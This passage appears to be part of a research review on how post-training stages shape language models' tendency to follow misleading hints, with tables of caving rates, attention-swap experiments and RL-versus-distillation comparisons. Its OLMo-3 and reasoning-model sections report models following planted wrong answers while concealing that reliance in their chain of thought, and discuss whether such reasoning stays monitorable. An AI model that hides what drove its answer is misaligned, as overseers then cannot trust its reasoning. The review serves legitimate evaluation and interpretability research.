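Three months earlier, largely the same group had reached a different conclusion about base models. In *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (July 2026), Gupta, Zhang and colleagues gave the base and instruct versions of five models identical prompts. Base Llama-3.1-8B caved on 11 of them and the instruct version on 5,953. In four of the five families, the base model's count was between 0.2% and 3.9% of the instruct model's. In the fifth, Qwen-2.5-7B, the base model caved more often than the instruct version. In OLMo-2-7B, the caving rate rose from 5.3% in the base model to 57.7% after supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The researchers concluded that alignment tuning, the training that turns a base model into an assistant, largely shapes this tendency to cave.

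The prompt format distorts that comparison. A chat template puts special markers around the user's and assistant's turns, and base models have had little or no training in answering in this format. In October, Gupta and colleagues found that four of six base models answered only 11% to 16% of the uncued questions correctly in chat format. A model can cave only on questions it answers correctly without the cue, so these models had few chances to cave.

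A lack of chances to cave cannot be the whole explanation, because in the July data, base Llama kept its correct answer on 3,162 prompts and caved on only 11. Some of those correct answers may have been luck, since a model that gives the same letter whatever the prompt contains will get some questions right, and hints will never change its answer. On one small question set, four different base models each resisted the cue 81 times and never caved. These identical counts fit the luck explanation and would be a strange coincidence if all four models were working out the answers.

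Both base and tuned models can process plain text that ends in an answer marker. The October experiments therefore compared them in each format, on questions that both versions answered correctly without the cue:

| Model | Base, chat | Tuned, chat | Base, plain text | Tuned, plain text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.0% | 47.5% | 75.1% | 58.4% |
| Gemma-2-2b | 0.0% | 62.2% | 69.9% | 62.4% |
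| Gemma-2-9B | 2.0% | 37.3% | 70.5% | 25.1% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 45.9% | 14.5% | 50.8% | 19.3% |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 20.5% | 14.8% | 24.8% | 7.8% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 19.4% | 77.4% | 33.1% | 43.0% |

In chat format, tuning seems to create caving in Llama, since the base model never caved. In plain text, Llama's base model caved more than the tuned one. Tuning significantly lowered plain-text caving in four of the six models. It raised plain-text caving only in OLMo-2-7B, and that rise was not significant when the researchers scored the written answers instead of the letter probabilities. The chat figures for Llama, the two Gemma models and OLMo-2 are based on only 31 to 51 questions each, because the base models answered so few questions correctly in that format.

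Independent work supports the October result. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026), Yao, Parihar and colleagues tested 13 checkpoints, including the same Tulu-3-8B and OLMo-2-7B stages, and found that a claim in the prompt already influenced every base model. They began the assistant's turn with "Answer:", and with that opening the chat template neither created nor removed the effect. The difficulty in chat format may therefore mostly be getting a base model to answer the question at all.

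### What a small amount of assistant training does

Very little training produces caving in chat format. Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned base Llama-3.1-8B for 50 steps on about 200 generic assistant examples, none of which contained a cue. On a fixed set of 400 cued prompts, the resulting models gave the cued answer 86% to 94% of the time. Tulu-3's SFT checkpoint, trained on 939,000 examples, did so 80% of the time. Even training on 200 examples of code produced rates of 81% to 91%.

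These rates include questions that the model could not answer without the cue, and the briefly tuned models knew fewer answers than the full SFT checkpoint. The heads still seem to be the same. Patching the top eight heads from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct reversed 54% to 73% of caved answers in models tuned on generic examples, while patching random heads reversed at most 3%.

Adding eight ordinary dialogue turns before the question raised the base model's rate of cued answers from 22% to 69%, with no change to its weights. On a separate set of questions, chosen without regard to any model's answers, the researchers compared these turns with the same texts written without chat roles. Among questions that the model answered correctly after either version, it followed the wrong hint on 46% with the roles and on none without them.

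Pretraining therefore seems to give the model the ability to follow a hint, and assistant training seems to make the model use that ability in chat format as a side effect. The large jump at SFT in the July data may mostly reflect OLMo-2 learning to answer in that format. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (Huang and Cai, 2026) tested 741 checkpoints from 30 model lineages on moral questions, and also found that in most lineages the models already yielded to a user's opinion before post-training.

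### A weaker pull or a firmer answer

Yao and colleagues point out another way in which caving rates can mislead. They measure how far the correct answer leads the hinted one before the hint, as a difference in log-probability, and call this the gap. The push is the part of that lead that the hint removes:

push = gap without the hint − gap with the hint

The model can switch to the hinted option only if the push is at least as large as the original gap. A hint with a push of 3 can overcome a gap of 2 but not a gap of 5. If the gap grows from 2 to 5, the model will stop switching to the hinted option even though the hint's push is unchanged.

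In the Tulu-3 and OLMo-2 checkpoints, post-training multiplied the top-ranked option's typical lead over the second by between two and twenty, depending on the lineage and the dataset. Some hints moved the tuned models more than their base models, but the tuned models could still switch to the hinted answer less often because their original answer had a larger lead.

The flip account covers two different changes. Training could weaken the pull of the lure, or it could strengthen the correct answer enough to outweigh the same pull. Either change would reduce the initial lure rate, but only the first would make a model less likely to follow the lure on questions where its answer is still uncertain. The distinction matters for Tulu-3 and OLMo-2 because their final training stage affected the pull itself.

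### What changed in the final RL stage

Gupta and colleagues compared each DPO checkpoint with the final checkpoint that RL produced from it. They ran 13 tests on Tulu-3 (8 and 70 billion parameters) and OLMo-2 (7, 13 and 32 billion), with up to four question sets per model. Each test used only questions that both checkpoints answered correctly without the cue. Susceptibility to the cue rose in 12 of the 13 tests, and 11 of those increases remained significant after correcting for multiple tests.

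The increases in susceptibility were modest. On one set of questions with mild hints, such as a hedged guess or a plain opinion, susceptibility rose by 0.075 in Tulu-3-8B and 0.074 in OLMo-2-7B, but by only 0.015 in OLMo-2-13B and 0.031 in OLMo-2-32B. The researchers used mild hints because Tulu-3 already followed the wrong hint on 98% to 100% of questions at both stages under two of the strongest wordings, which left no room for an increase. The largest increase, 0.116, was for OLMo-2-7B on arithmetic, but it was measured on only 28 problems.

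The type of cue also mattered. In Tulu-3-8B, susceptibility to a wrong few-shot example rose by 0.132, while susceptibility to suggested answers in their original wording rose by 0.009, which is too small to distinguish from zero.

The choice of training recipe can affect susceptibility more than the RL stage does. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct starts from the same base model as Tulu-3-8B, but its susceptibility was about 0.15 lower than the final Tulu-3 model's. That difference is twice the rise from the RL stage on mild hints.

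The hint's pull seems to have grown during RL, since a loss of confidence does not explain the rise. If RL had made the correct answers less firm, the same hint would have had more effect, but confidence on the uncued questions did not change reliably. Yao and colleagues also found that Tulu-3's lead was about the same before and after RL. However, they found that hints moved every model in the Llama-3.1 family, including Tulu-3, about as much as they moved the base model. The RL effect is a small change within that range.

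Tulu-3-70B was the only test without a rise. Its change was −0.001, with a 95% confidence interval of ±0.002. Despite the narrow interval, this result is uninformative about RL in large models, because the RL update to the 70B model was 45 times smaller, relative to the size of the weights, than the update to the 8B model. An update that small was unlikely to produce a measurable effect.

Other measures of sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter a user, moved less. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) scored Tulu-3-8B on three benchmarks that include pushback from users, political opinions and personal advice, and the scores rose by 0.3 to 1.5 percentage points from DPO to the final checkpoint. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) found that the rate at which OLMo-3-7B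 gives up a correct answer when the user objects stayed level through RLVR. The growing pull may therefore be specific to hints that come with the question.

### Swapping attention between checkpoints

RL could have increased susceptibility through changes in different parts of the network. Gupta and colleagues tested one possibility, attention patterns, by swapping them between the DPO and RL checkpoints. An attention pattern is the set of weights that determines how much information each position takes from each earlier position.

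They chose the six layers directly below the first layer with a reader head, which are layers 10 to 15 in Tulu-3-8B and 12 to 17 in OLMo-2-7B. They ran the same prompt through both checkpoints and recorded the patterns. Then they reran one checkpoint with the other's patterns in those six layers, leaving all its weights as they were. The checkpoint that supplies the patterns is the donor. If S stands for susceptibility, the fraction of the difference that the swap moves is

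M = (S after swap − S before swap) / (S of donor − S before swap)

An M of 1 means the swap gave the checkpoint the donor's full susceptibility, and an M of 0 means it had no effect. On new questions with suggested answers, giving the DPO checkpoint the RL checkpoint's attention made it more susceptible, and the reverse swap made the RL checkpoint less susceptible. M was 0.72 and 0.73 for the two swaps in Tulu-3 and 0.61 and 0.62 in OLMo-2. Answers to uncued questions stayed correct.

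These fractions are large, but the difference between stages is small. If that difference is about 0.075, as in the tests with mild hints, the swap would change the probability of the hinted answer by about five percentage points. The samples were also small, with 57 questions for Tulu-3 and 54 for OLMo-2.

Replacing attention patterns in any layers might disturb a model enough to change its answers. Before the test, the researchers therefore required the six middle layers to move more than twice as much of the difference as the strongest control set. Tulu-3 did not meet this requirement, because two random sets of layers moved 63% to 74% of the difference, about as much as the middle layers did. Both sets included layer 17, which contains Tulu-3's main writer head.

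The researchers then drew 20 new random sets of layers for each model, excluding the middle layers and the layers with reader or writer heads. M stayed between −0.3 and 0.3 in all 80 results across the two models and two directions. In Tulu-3, swapping layer 17 alone moved 64% to 68% of the difference, and swapping it together with the middle layers moved 88% to 89%. The effect extends beyond the six layers, but it does not appear for layers chosen at random elsewhere. The finding about layer 17 needs a fresh test because the researchers noticed it only after seeing the first results, and on the same questions.

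They also tried the swap with two cue types not used to find the heads. Three of the four combinations of model and cue differed measurably between stages, and in those three the swap moved 48% to 78% of the difference. The results again failed to meet a preset rule, because one random control in Tulu-3 reached 47%, above the 30% limit.

In a related test, they scaled attention to the cue until one checkpoint's reader heads attended to the cued letter as often as the other's. This moved between 51% and 139% of the difference, which failed the preset rule of at least 60% in all four cases. Across the project, they list 13 preset rules that their results did not meet. Their log of these rules has no external timestamps, so readers cannot verify the dates.

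The change from RL seems to lie largely in the queries of the middle layers, which help determine what each position attends to. Swapping only the queries moved 54% to 57% of the difference in OLMo-2 and 46% to 50% in Tulu-3. Greater attention to the hint does not fully explain the change. In OLMo-2, the reader heads' total attention to the text of the cue fell slightly while caving rose. In Tulu-3, scaling the attention of the three reader heads alone did not move susceptibility towards the other checkpoint.

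The same layers already affected susceptibility before any post-training. In base Llama-3.1-8B, raising their attention to the cue from zero to four times its normal level steadily increased susceptibility from 0.05 to 0.23. The final RL stage therefore seems to have adjusted an effect that was already present after pretraining.

### When the model reasons first

All of these results concern immediate answers. As noted earlier, letting Tulu-3-8B reason first reduced caving far more on arithmetic than on knowledge questions. Gupta and colleagues also give the results for the DPO and RL checkpoints separately, which is more informative. The last column shows the proportional fall in caving:

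| Questions | Checkpoint | Caving, immediate answer | Caving after reasoning | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | DPO | 0.79 | 0.19 | 76% |
| Arithmetic | RL | 0.90 | 0.01 | 99% |
| Knowledge | DPO | 0.88 | 0.63 | 28% |
| Knowledge | RL | 0.96 | 0.65 | 32% |

On arithmetic, the RL checkpoint followed the wrong hint more often than the checkpoint before it when it answered immediately, and far less often when it reasoned first. The improvement therefore came from the reasoning, since the first response had become worse. Looking only at the answers given after reasoning would hide this decline and could suggest that RL had improved the first response.

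On knowledge questions, the RL checkpoint followed the wrong hint more often than the model did before RL when it answered immediately, and about as often when it reasoned first. These questions leave nothing to recalculate, so while reasoning it probably had to rely on the same memory that the hint had already outweighed.

The reasoning also rarely mentioned the hint. A keyword search flagged only two of 109 chains of thought in which Tulu-3 and OLMo-2 checkpoints had followed the wrong hint on knowledge questions, and neither referred to the hint. Studies that track sycophancy through the chain of thought can examine the reasoning more closely.

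The samples are again small, with 129 arithmetic and 111 knowledge cases across both checkpoints. The program that extracted the final answers also misread some chains that stopped early or corrected themselves. The difference between arithmetic and knowledge is much too large to be due to chance. The comparison between the two checkpoints is less reliable, because they may not have answered the same questions correctly.

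### What this means for the flip account

The initial pull of the lure grew during RLVR, the last stage of these pipelines, in almost every test. It should have weakened if the flip account held for RLVR in general, so RLVR does not reliably produce a flip. This fits the earlier point that the reward does not depend on a model's first guess.

We can conclude much less about reasoning models from this result. Training a model to reason at length might let its first response deteriorate further, since the model has plenty of room to correct it later. It might also improve the first response, if repeated practice on a type of problem makes the solution easier to recognise. The Think version of OLMo-3 allows a closer test.

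The comparison also does not isolate the effect of the reward, because the RL stage added further training on a particular set of prompts, and that alone could have changed how the model attends to a hint. A control run on the same prompts with random rewards would help separate the two effects. The result concerns only RL, so it does not show whether distillation changes the initial disposition.

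Part of the effect may also be specific to lettered options. Yao and colleagues found that the sentence "One of the listed options is B", which recommends nothing, pushed models towards B at least half as strongly as a professor's statement that the answer was B. The boxer question suggests its wrong answer only through a stereotype, without naming it. When Gupta and colleagues gave both the hint and the answers in words, patching the cue-following heads reversed only 20% of the answers in which Gemma-2-2b had given in to the hint, and 15% in Llama-3.1-8B. Random controls reversed under 4%, so these heads contribute, but most of the hint's effect must come through other pathways.

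The internal signal may also change once a model starts to reason. In the July experiments, each type of cue had a direction in the activations that distinguished caving from resisting in immediate answers. In a small pilot with chains of thought, Gupta and colleagues found a much weaker direction that was almost unrelated to the original one. If the same is true of R1-Distill, it would help explain why Liu and Sreedhar could not control its answers by pushing along a fixed direction they had found before the reasoning began.

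## OLMo-3: following and admitting hints in the Instruct and Think models

Unlike Tulu-3 and OLMo-2, the OLMo-3 family includes both instruct and reasoning models. At each size, the Instruct and Think models share a base model, and the Allen Institute for AI again published a checkpoint after each training stage. Comparing these checkpoints may help explain the large gap in lure rates that Liu and Sreedhar found between the 32B Instruct and Think models.

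### How the two branches were trained

Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, describe the same three stages for both branches, with different data:

| Stage | Think | Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Base model | Think model after SFT |
| SFT | About 2.3 million examples with reasoning, mostly from QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1 | About 2.2 million examples without reasoning |
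| DPO | 200,000 pairs of responses with reasoning | 260,000 pairs without reasoning, some from longer conversations |
| RLVR | About 100,000 prompts, with responses of up to 32,000 tokens | Easier maths and code, with responses of up to 8,000 tokens (7B) or 16,000 (32B) |

The Instruct model is trained from the Think model's SFT checkpoint rather than from the base model. It has therefore already had the first stage of reasoning training and cannot serve as a control with no reasoning training. In a trial at 7B, starting from this checkpoint raised the average benchmark score from 44.5 to 47.8.

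This complicates the test of the flip account. Suppose the first stage of reasoning training removed the leaning towards "boxer". The Instruct model would have inherited that change, and both finished models might favour "technician" at the last prompt token. Their equal initial dispositions would then look like evidence against a flip, even though one had happened. The base model is a better control, but it is imperfect because its training already included some instruction data and reasoning text.

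Instruct training removes most of the visible correction. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) compared the two 7B SFT checkpoints on maths and knowledge questions without misleading cues and found self-correction in 34.5% of the Think outputs and 1.0% of the Instruct outputs.

### A planted answer at four checkpoints

In a post on the LessWrong forum, Dhoot traced the effect of one hint through OLMo-3's training. Dhoot, Hao and Roe (2026) later reported the full rates in *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (CoT is short for chain of thought). They tested the 32B base model and the Think model after SFT, DPO and RLVR, but not the Instruct branch.

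The hint is a block of fake metadata that lists a wrong option as the answer. The questions come from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam benchmark. The researchers kept questions that all four checkpoints answered correctly at least half the time, chose the hardest 100, and sampled 20 responses per question from each checkpoint.

The main results count answers given after reasoning. In a second condition the model had to answer immediately, which is the closest this study comes to measuring the initial disposition. Net following is the rate at which the model chose the hinted option minus the rate at which it chose that option without the hint:

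| Checkpoint | Followed the hint after reasoning | Net following after reasoning | Net following, immediate answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 11% | 4 points | 11 points |
| Think, SFT | 19% | 19 points | 30 points |
| Think, DPO | 15% | 11 points | 9 points |
| Think, RLVR | 10% | 7 points | 19 points |

After reasoning, the model followed the hint less at each stage from SFT onwards. Dhoot found the same order on 60 questions from GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, with 10 responses to each.

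In the immediate answers, by contrast, net following fell by 21 points at DPO, which looks like a flip, and then rose by 10 points at RLVR. So at RLVR, immediate answers got worse while answers after reasoning improved. Gupta and colleagues found the same pattern in Tulu-3-8B on arithmetic, but this model, unlike Tulu, was trained to reason at length.

If reasoning never added a lure (h = 0), the formula from the first section implies that it removed roughly 37% of the initial net following at SFT and 63% at RLVR. Between those checkpoints, net following after reasoning fell from 19 points to 7. The weaker initial leaning alone would have reduced it to about 12 points, and the higher correction rate alone to about 11, so a partial flip and better correction contributed about equally. At the DPO checkpoint, reasoning made no significant difference.

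In immediate answers, the finished Think model followed the hint more often than the base model did, which is the opposite of a flip. This comparison is less reliable because the base model needed a different prompt with worked examples, and many of its responses rambled without using the hint.

### How far to trust the immediate answers

The unfamiliar format may distort the immediate answers. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) reports that suppressing reasoning in the 7B Think models reduced accuracy by 18% on school-level word problems and by 32% on geometry.

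This affects how to interpret the 19 points after RLVR. The filter selected questions that the checkpoints could usually answer, but not necessarily without reasoning. A model with no answer of its own might choose the hinted option because nothing else in the prompt favours one. The rise at RLVR could therefore reflect a stronger pull from the hint or, in Yao and colleagues' terms, a smaller gap for the hint to overcome. Dhoot and colleagues do not test whether the change between stages is significant. In another of their experiments, OLMo-3-32B often failed to give an immediate answer within its token limit.

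Huang and Cai separately measured how both 7B branches respond before reasoning. They wrote a verdict on a moral question into the assistant's turn, added a reply from the user, and read the probabilities of "wrong" and "acceptable" as the model's next word. In the base model, an opposing opinion raised the probability of abandoning the verdict by 0.54 more than a neutral remark did. Instruct training lowered this figure and Think training raised it, each by roughly 0.15 or less.

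The rise in the Think branch is evidence against a general flip, since reasoning training made the first response more sensitive to pressure. This evidence is indirect because the researchers planted both verdicts on every question, so abandoning a verdict could mean either correcting a mistake or giving in to the user.

They also tested how well earlier checkpoints predicted which questions each finished model yielded on, after allowing for answers that changed without pressure. Using the SFT checkpoint reduced the remaining prediction error by 89% for Think and 53% for Instruct, while using the base model reduced it by at most 15%. For five OLMo-3 models trained by RL directly from the base, using the base reduced the error by 33% to 94%. Supervised training on reasoning text therefore seems to change which questions a model initially yields on more than RL does, even if the average amount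 of yielding changes little.

The effect of DPO depends on the branch or on the kind of pressure. Blank and colleagues tested the 7B Instruct branch by having a user object to correct answers. The model gave up its answer 12% of the time after SFT and 32% after DPO. In the 32B Think branch, however, DPO reduced hint-following. Much of the DPO data in both branches pairs a preferred response from Qwen3-32B with a rejected one from the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B, with reasoning on for Think and off for Instruct. When Blank and colleagues swapped the preferred and rejected responses in that part of the Instruct data, the rate at which the model gave up correct answers fell to 0.6%. The two studies also differ in model size and in when the pressure is applied, so they do not show that reasoning made the difference.

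### Following a hint and admitting it

Dhoot and colleagues also measured a concealment rate, the share of followed hints for which a judge model found no sign in the chain of thought that the answer relied on the hint. The rate was 43% after SFT, 57% after DPO and 51% after RLVR, but the change from DPO to RLVR was not significant. The base model's rate was 78%, mostly because of its rambling responses.

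The SFT checkpoint was thus the most likely both to acknowledge the hint and to follow it. In about half of the SFT cases that Dhoot classified with Claude's help, the model worked out the correct answer, noted that the metadata gave a different one, and gave the hinted answer anyway. One chain of thought ended with "I'll go with B, but I'm not sure why". After DPO, the model more often altered a calculation or reinterpreted the question until the hinted option seemed right.

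A high admission rate doesn't show that a model resists hints, because researchers calculate the rate only from cases in which the model followed the hint. For example, a model that followed a hint on 50 of 100 questions and admitted it on 45 of those would have an admission rate of 90%. A model that followed the hint on only 2 questions and admitted it on neither would have a rate of zero, even though it is far more resistant.

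When a model openly follows a hint, its reasoning has addressed the hint but failed to correct the wrong answer it suggested. The admission rate leaves out successful corrections, in which the reasoning mentions the hint and rejects it. A high admission rate therefore doesn't support the view that reasoning training adds a later correction.

A model can also mention a hint without admitting that the hint influenced its answer. In 76% of the final Think model's concealed cases, the chain of thought still named the metadata. In many of these, the model cited the fake success rate next to the planted answer and treated it as a clue, but didn't acknowledge relying on the answer itself.

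Other measures of honesty can move in the opposite direction. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) scored how much OLMo-3's explanations help predict its behaviour. The score rose through post-training in both branches, although it dropped when Instruct SFT began from the Think checkpoint.

### Admission rates in other models

The first reasoning models admitted following cues more often than the instruct models of the time. Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 and Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, tested seven kinds of cue. In one, a black square marked the correct option in a series of easy examples and then a possibly wrong option in the real question. When the square changed their answers, the reasoning models from Qwen, DeepSeek and Google described its influence 17%, 25% and 35% of the time. The highest rate among the non-reasoning models was 3%, for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

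Admission rates depended heavily on the cue. When the prompt said that a Stanford professor favoured an option, the reasoning models admitted the influence in 47% to 68% of cases. When a user asked "Are you sure?", almost none did. The cues typically changed 10% to 30% of the reasoning models' answers. The researchers recorded every answer after the model had reasoned, so their results do not show how the models were initially disposed to answer.

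Chen and colleagues reported low acknowledgment rates the same year in *Reasoning models don't always say what they think*. In their tests, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged influential hints 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time, according to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026).

Young then tested 12 open reasoning models with the same six categories of hint and found admission rates from 39.7% to 89.9%. DeepSeek-R1's rate was 74.8%, but it had not necessarily become more honest, because Young's hints were more explicit, the judge used a broader definition of acknowledgement, and the provider may have updated the model.

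The two OLMo-3 Think models in that study again show that a model that resists hints more often can admit following them less often. The 32B model, from the later 3.1 release, changed to the hinted answer in 34.0% of hinted runs and admitted it in 81.0% of those cases. The 7B model changed in 26.3% of hinted runs and admitted it in 56.9% of those cases. However, a second method of classifying the reasoning reversed the order, with admission rates of 71.9% for the 32B model and 80.2% for the 7B.

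These follow rates are much higher than the 10% in the LessWrong experiment, partly because Young included questions that the models got wrong without a hint. One of the six hints also presented a leaked answer with an instruction to use it, so models that followed it may have been obeying the instruction as much as making an error.

Dhoot and colleagues tested 11 models, most of them newer, and found no significant link between how often a model followed hints and how often it concealed doing so. Gemini 3 Flash followed the simple metadata hint most often but concealed this at only an average rate, while GPT-5.5 concealed it most often and followed the hint moderately often. When the hint required a calculation, Claude Opus 4.8 still followed it often and almost always admitted it.

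A hint may affect a model's answer even if the chain of thought omits it. In *Catching rationalization in the act* (2026), probes trained on other models could recover the hinted option at the end of the reasoning even when the text never mentioned it. The only comparable evidence for OLMo-3 is a hurried write-up, *Reasoning Model Activations May Encode Hint Influence That Chain-of-Thought Doesn't Reveal*. There, a probe at the last prompt token of the 32B Think model partly predicted which answers a hint would change. The probe may have detected only which questions were difficult, and the author had not yet run the control that would test this.

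## Nine reasoning models and their base models: what RL and distillation change

In OLMo-3, the set of questions on which the model initially yielded to a misleading cue changed more under supervised training on reasoning text than under RL. Several studies of mathematical reasoning have found a similar contrast between the two kinds of training. None of them used misleading cues, so their evidence is indirect, but they cover more models and examine in more detail what training changes inside them.

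A reasoning model could outperform its base model because it has learned new reasoning steps, such as checking a result, or because it has learned when to use steps the base model could already perform. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these possibilities using nine pairs of base and reasoning models. For each pair, they tried to rebuild the reasoning model's performance from the base model and a handful of steering vectors.

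### Rebuilding a reasoning model from its base

They began by sorting the reasoning model's sentences into kinds of behaviour. They collected 430,000 sentences of reasoning from answers to about 12,000 exam questions, averaged the activations within each sentence, and trained a sparse autoencoder on the averages. The versions they selected had only 5 to 15 components. Most components matched a recognisable behaviour, such as restating the problem, doing a calculation or announcing an answer. For one model, a person labelled the 15 components without seeing the automatic labels, and the two sets of labels agreed at least partly on 14.

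The next step was to find a vector for each behaviour in the base model. The base model read the reasoning model's solutions to about 9,800 questions. Wherever its own top prediction differed from the next token in the text, the researchers looked up which behaviour was active in the reasoning model. They then adjusted that behaviour's vector so that adding it made the base model more likely to produce the reasoning model's token:

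h′ = h + α(h, c) v_c

Here h is the base model's activation at one layer, a little over a third of the way through the model, and v_c is the vector for behaviour c. A small network, trained along with the vectors, sets the strength α at each position.

The two models then work as a hybrid. Both process the same text, and when they agree on the next token, the hybrid outputs it. When they disagree, the reasoning model's activations select a behaviour, and the matching vector steers the base model, which generates the token. The reasoning model therefore determines when each behaviour is needed, and the base model has to carry it out.

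Recovery is the share of the accuracy gap that the hybrid closes:

recovery = (hybrid − base) / (reasoning model − base)

On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, Qwen2.5-32B alone scored 69.5%, its RL-trained counterpart 97.2% and the hybrid 95.5%, a recovery of 94%. The other two benchmarks use competition mathematics. The recovery figures, in percent, were as follows, with the mean of the three benchmarks in the last column:

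| Reasoning model | Base model | GSM8K | MATH500 | Held-out MATH | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **RL** | | | | | |
| ORZ-0.5B | Qwen2.5-0.5B | 83 | 95 | 107 | 95 |
| ORZ-1.5B | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 71 | 83 | 88 | 81 |
| ORZ-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | 88 | 50 | 49 | 62 |
| ORZ-32B | Qwen2.5-32B | 94 | 60 | 49 | 68 |
| **Distillation** | | | | | |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | −3 | 6 | −9 | −2 |
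| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | −3 | 1 | −6 | −3 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | Qwen2.5-14B | 22 | 18 | 15 | 19 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Qwen2.5-32B | 32 | 15 | 13 | 20 |
| **Supervised training, then RL** | | | | | |
| QwQ-32B | Qwen2.5-32B | 29 | 14 | 16 | 20 |

The four Open-Reasoner-Zero (ORZ) models, trained by RL directly from the base models, average 76%. Venhoff and colleagues report an average of 11% for the four distilled models, but the figures in their table average 8%, or 11% if QwQ-32B is included. Both averages are far below that of the ORZ models.

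Recovery was about zero in the two smaller distilled models and about 20% in the two larger ones. The researchers suggest that larger base models may already have learned more of the behaviours in the teacher's text. But the two smaller models also start from different kinds of base model, a mathematics-specialised Qwen and a Llama, so size is not the only difference.

The RL hybrids steered only 5% to 12% of tokens, so the vectors had little opportunity to determine the answers. Control runs on two of the RL pairs support this. On those pairs, the full method recovered about 77% of the gap, while choosing a behaviour at random recovered 20% to 28%. Replacing the vectors with random directions made the hybrid worse than the base model.

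Venhoff and colleagues infer that RL mainly teaches a model when to use mechanisms it already has, while distillation also changes the mechanisms. This makes sense because RL builds on the model's own successful attempts, while distillation trains the model to imitate text that may contain steps it cannot yet perform.

One example resembles a later correction. A problem asked for the largest possible value of an expression, and the base model got it wrong. The hybrid built with ORZ-32B first arrived at 1, rejected this as too low, and then found the correct answer, 17. So the base model could revise an answer when the vectors induced it to. But the wrong answer came partway through the written reasoning, so the example does not show which answer the model favoured at the last prompt token.

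### Do the vectors simply fit distilled models worse?

The vectors fit the distilled models worse than the RL-trained models. On held-out text, the steered base models predicted the distilled models' words less well. Venhoff and colleagues present this as a second, independent finding that agrees with the first. But the hybrids use the same vectors, so a poor fit would lower recovery whatever its cause. The researchers acknowledge that the low recovery could reflect the limits of their optimisation rather than a real change in mechanisms.

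Wording is one possible cause. The vectors are trained to reproduce the reasoning model's exact next token, and distilled models copy their teacher's style. A base model that could do the same calculation in other words would still be counted as disagreeing. On MATH500, 82% of the steering in the R1-Distill-Qwen-14B hybrid was for restating the problem, 17% was for remarks about the model's own thinking, and under 1% was for numerical calculation. In the ORZ-32B hybrid, calculation had the largest share. The vectors for the distilled model may have mostly reproduced its style.

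DeepSeek trained its distilled models on 800,000 samples generated by R1, while the ORZ models learned from their own attempts. The two groups therefore differ in training method, data and developer at once, and every RL-trained model in the comparison comes from the Qwen2.5 family.

Missing knowledge could explain the Llama result in particular. Llama-3.1-8B scored 46% on GSM8K and 32% on MATH500, while its distilled version scored 94% on both. If distillation taught the model mathematics it did not know, a vector for "do a calculation" could not supply that knowledge.

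The two 32B pairs are evidence against this last objection. ORZ-32B and R1-Distill-Qwen-32B start from the same base model and score within two percentage points of each other on every benchmark, yet mean recovery was 68% for one and 20% for the other. The base model evidently had enough knowledge to reach that accuracy through RL. A difference in wording could still explain the gap. Distilling the same solutions, rewritten in the base model's style, would help test this.

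QwQ-32B had the usual sequence of supervised training followed by RL. Its recovery was the same as the distilled model's, so the later RL stage did not make its overall change resemble that of a model trained with RL alone. This is only one model, but it suggests that we should not expect a typical reasoning model to resemble the ORZ series.

### Few tokens or many

Comparisons of individual tokens show the same contrast without relying on steering vectors. *Sparse but Critical* (Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team, 2026) took responses to AIME 2024 problems from RL-trained versions of Qwen2.5-32B and compared each model's predictions with the base model's at every position in the same text. The predictions were almost identical at more than 83% of positions under an RL recipe called DAPO, and at more than 98% under SimpleRL, a more restrictive recipe. Supervised training of the same base model changed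 predictions at many more positions, throughout the response.

Even where the predictions clearly differed, RL had mostly reordered options that were already likely under the base model. The RL model's top prediction was among the base model's top three in over 80% of these cases for DAPO and over 90% for SimpleRL.

These few differences account for most of the improvement. When the researchers let the SimpleRL model choose an average of 38 tokens per response and the base model write the rest, accuracy rose from 8% to the RL model's 25%. Putting 29 of the base model's choices into the RL model's responses lowered accuracy back to 8%. The stronger DAPO model needed more replacements, 280 to raise the base model's accuracy and 173 to lower the RL model's. *On the Direction of RLVR Updates for LLM Reasoning* (2026) also reports that replacing a small share of tokens can recover an RL model's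 accuracy.

Supervised training has a wider effect than RL, but apparently not because the model learns more. *SRFT* (Fu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) applied both methods to Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Supervised training shifted token probabilities across the whole response, whereas RL shifted only a small subset, which excluded most numbers and mathematical statements. But average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks was similar, at 47.3% after supervised training and 49.4% after RL.

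The changes to the weights follow this pattern too. In *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models*, Cai, Cao and colleagues (2025) found that supervised training and distillation changed the weights by one to two orders of magnitude more than RL did. They also split the RL update to each weight matrix into components and kept only the strongest one, rescaled to the strength of the full update. The resulting models averaged about 99% of the fully trained models' accuracy. After supervised training or distillation, the same procedure needed many more components.

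They also found that supervised training and distillation noticeably shifted the token embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens before the first layer, while RL left them almost unchanged. This finding bears more directly on the initial disposition because a shift in the embeddings alters how the model processes the prompt, before it writes anything.

Even sparse token changes could include a change in the model's first answer. If the base model would immediately answer "boxer" and the RL-trained model "technician", the two responses could differ at a single token. The token comparisons above used responses in which the model reasoned before answering, so they didn't measure what either model would have answered immediately. Small RL updates can also affect immediate answers, as they did in Tulu-3-8B, where the last training stage increased the influence of a wrong hint.

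### What is new inside a distilled model

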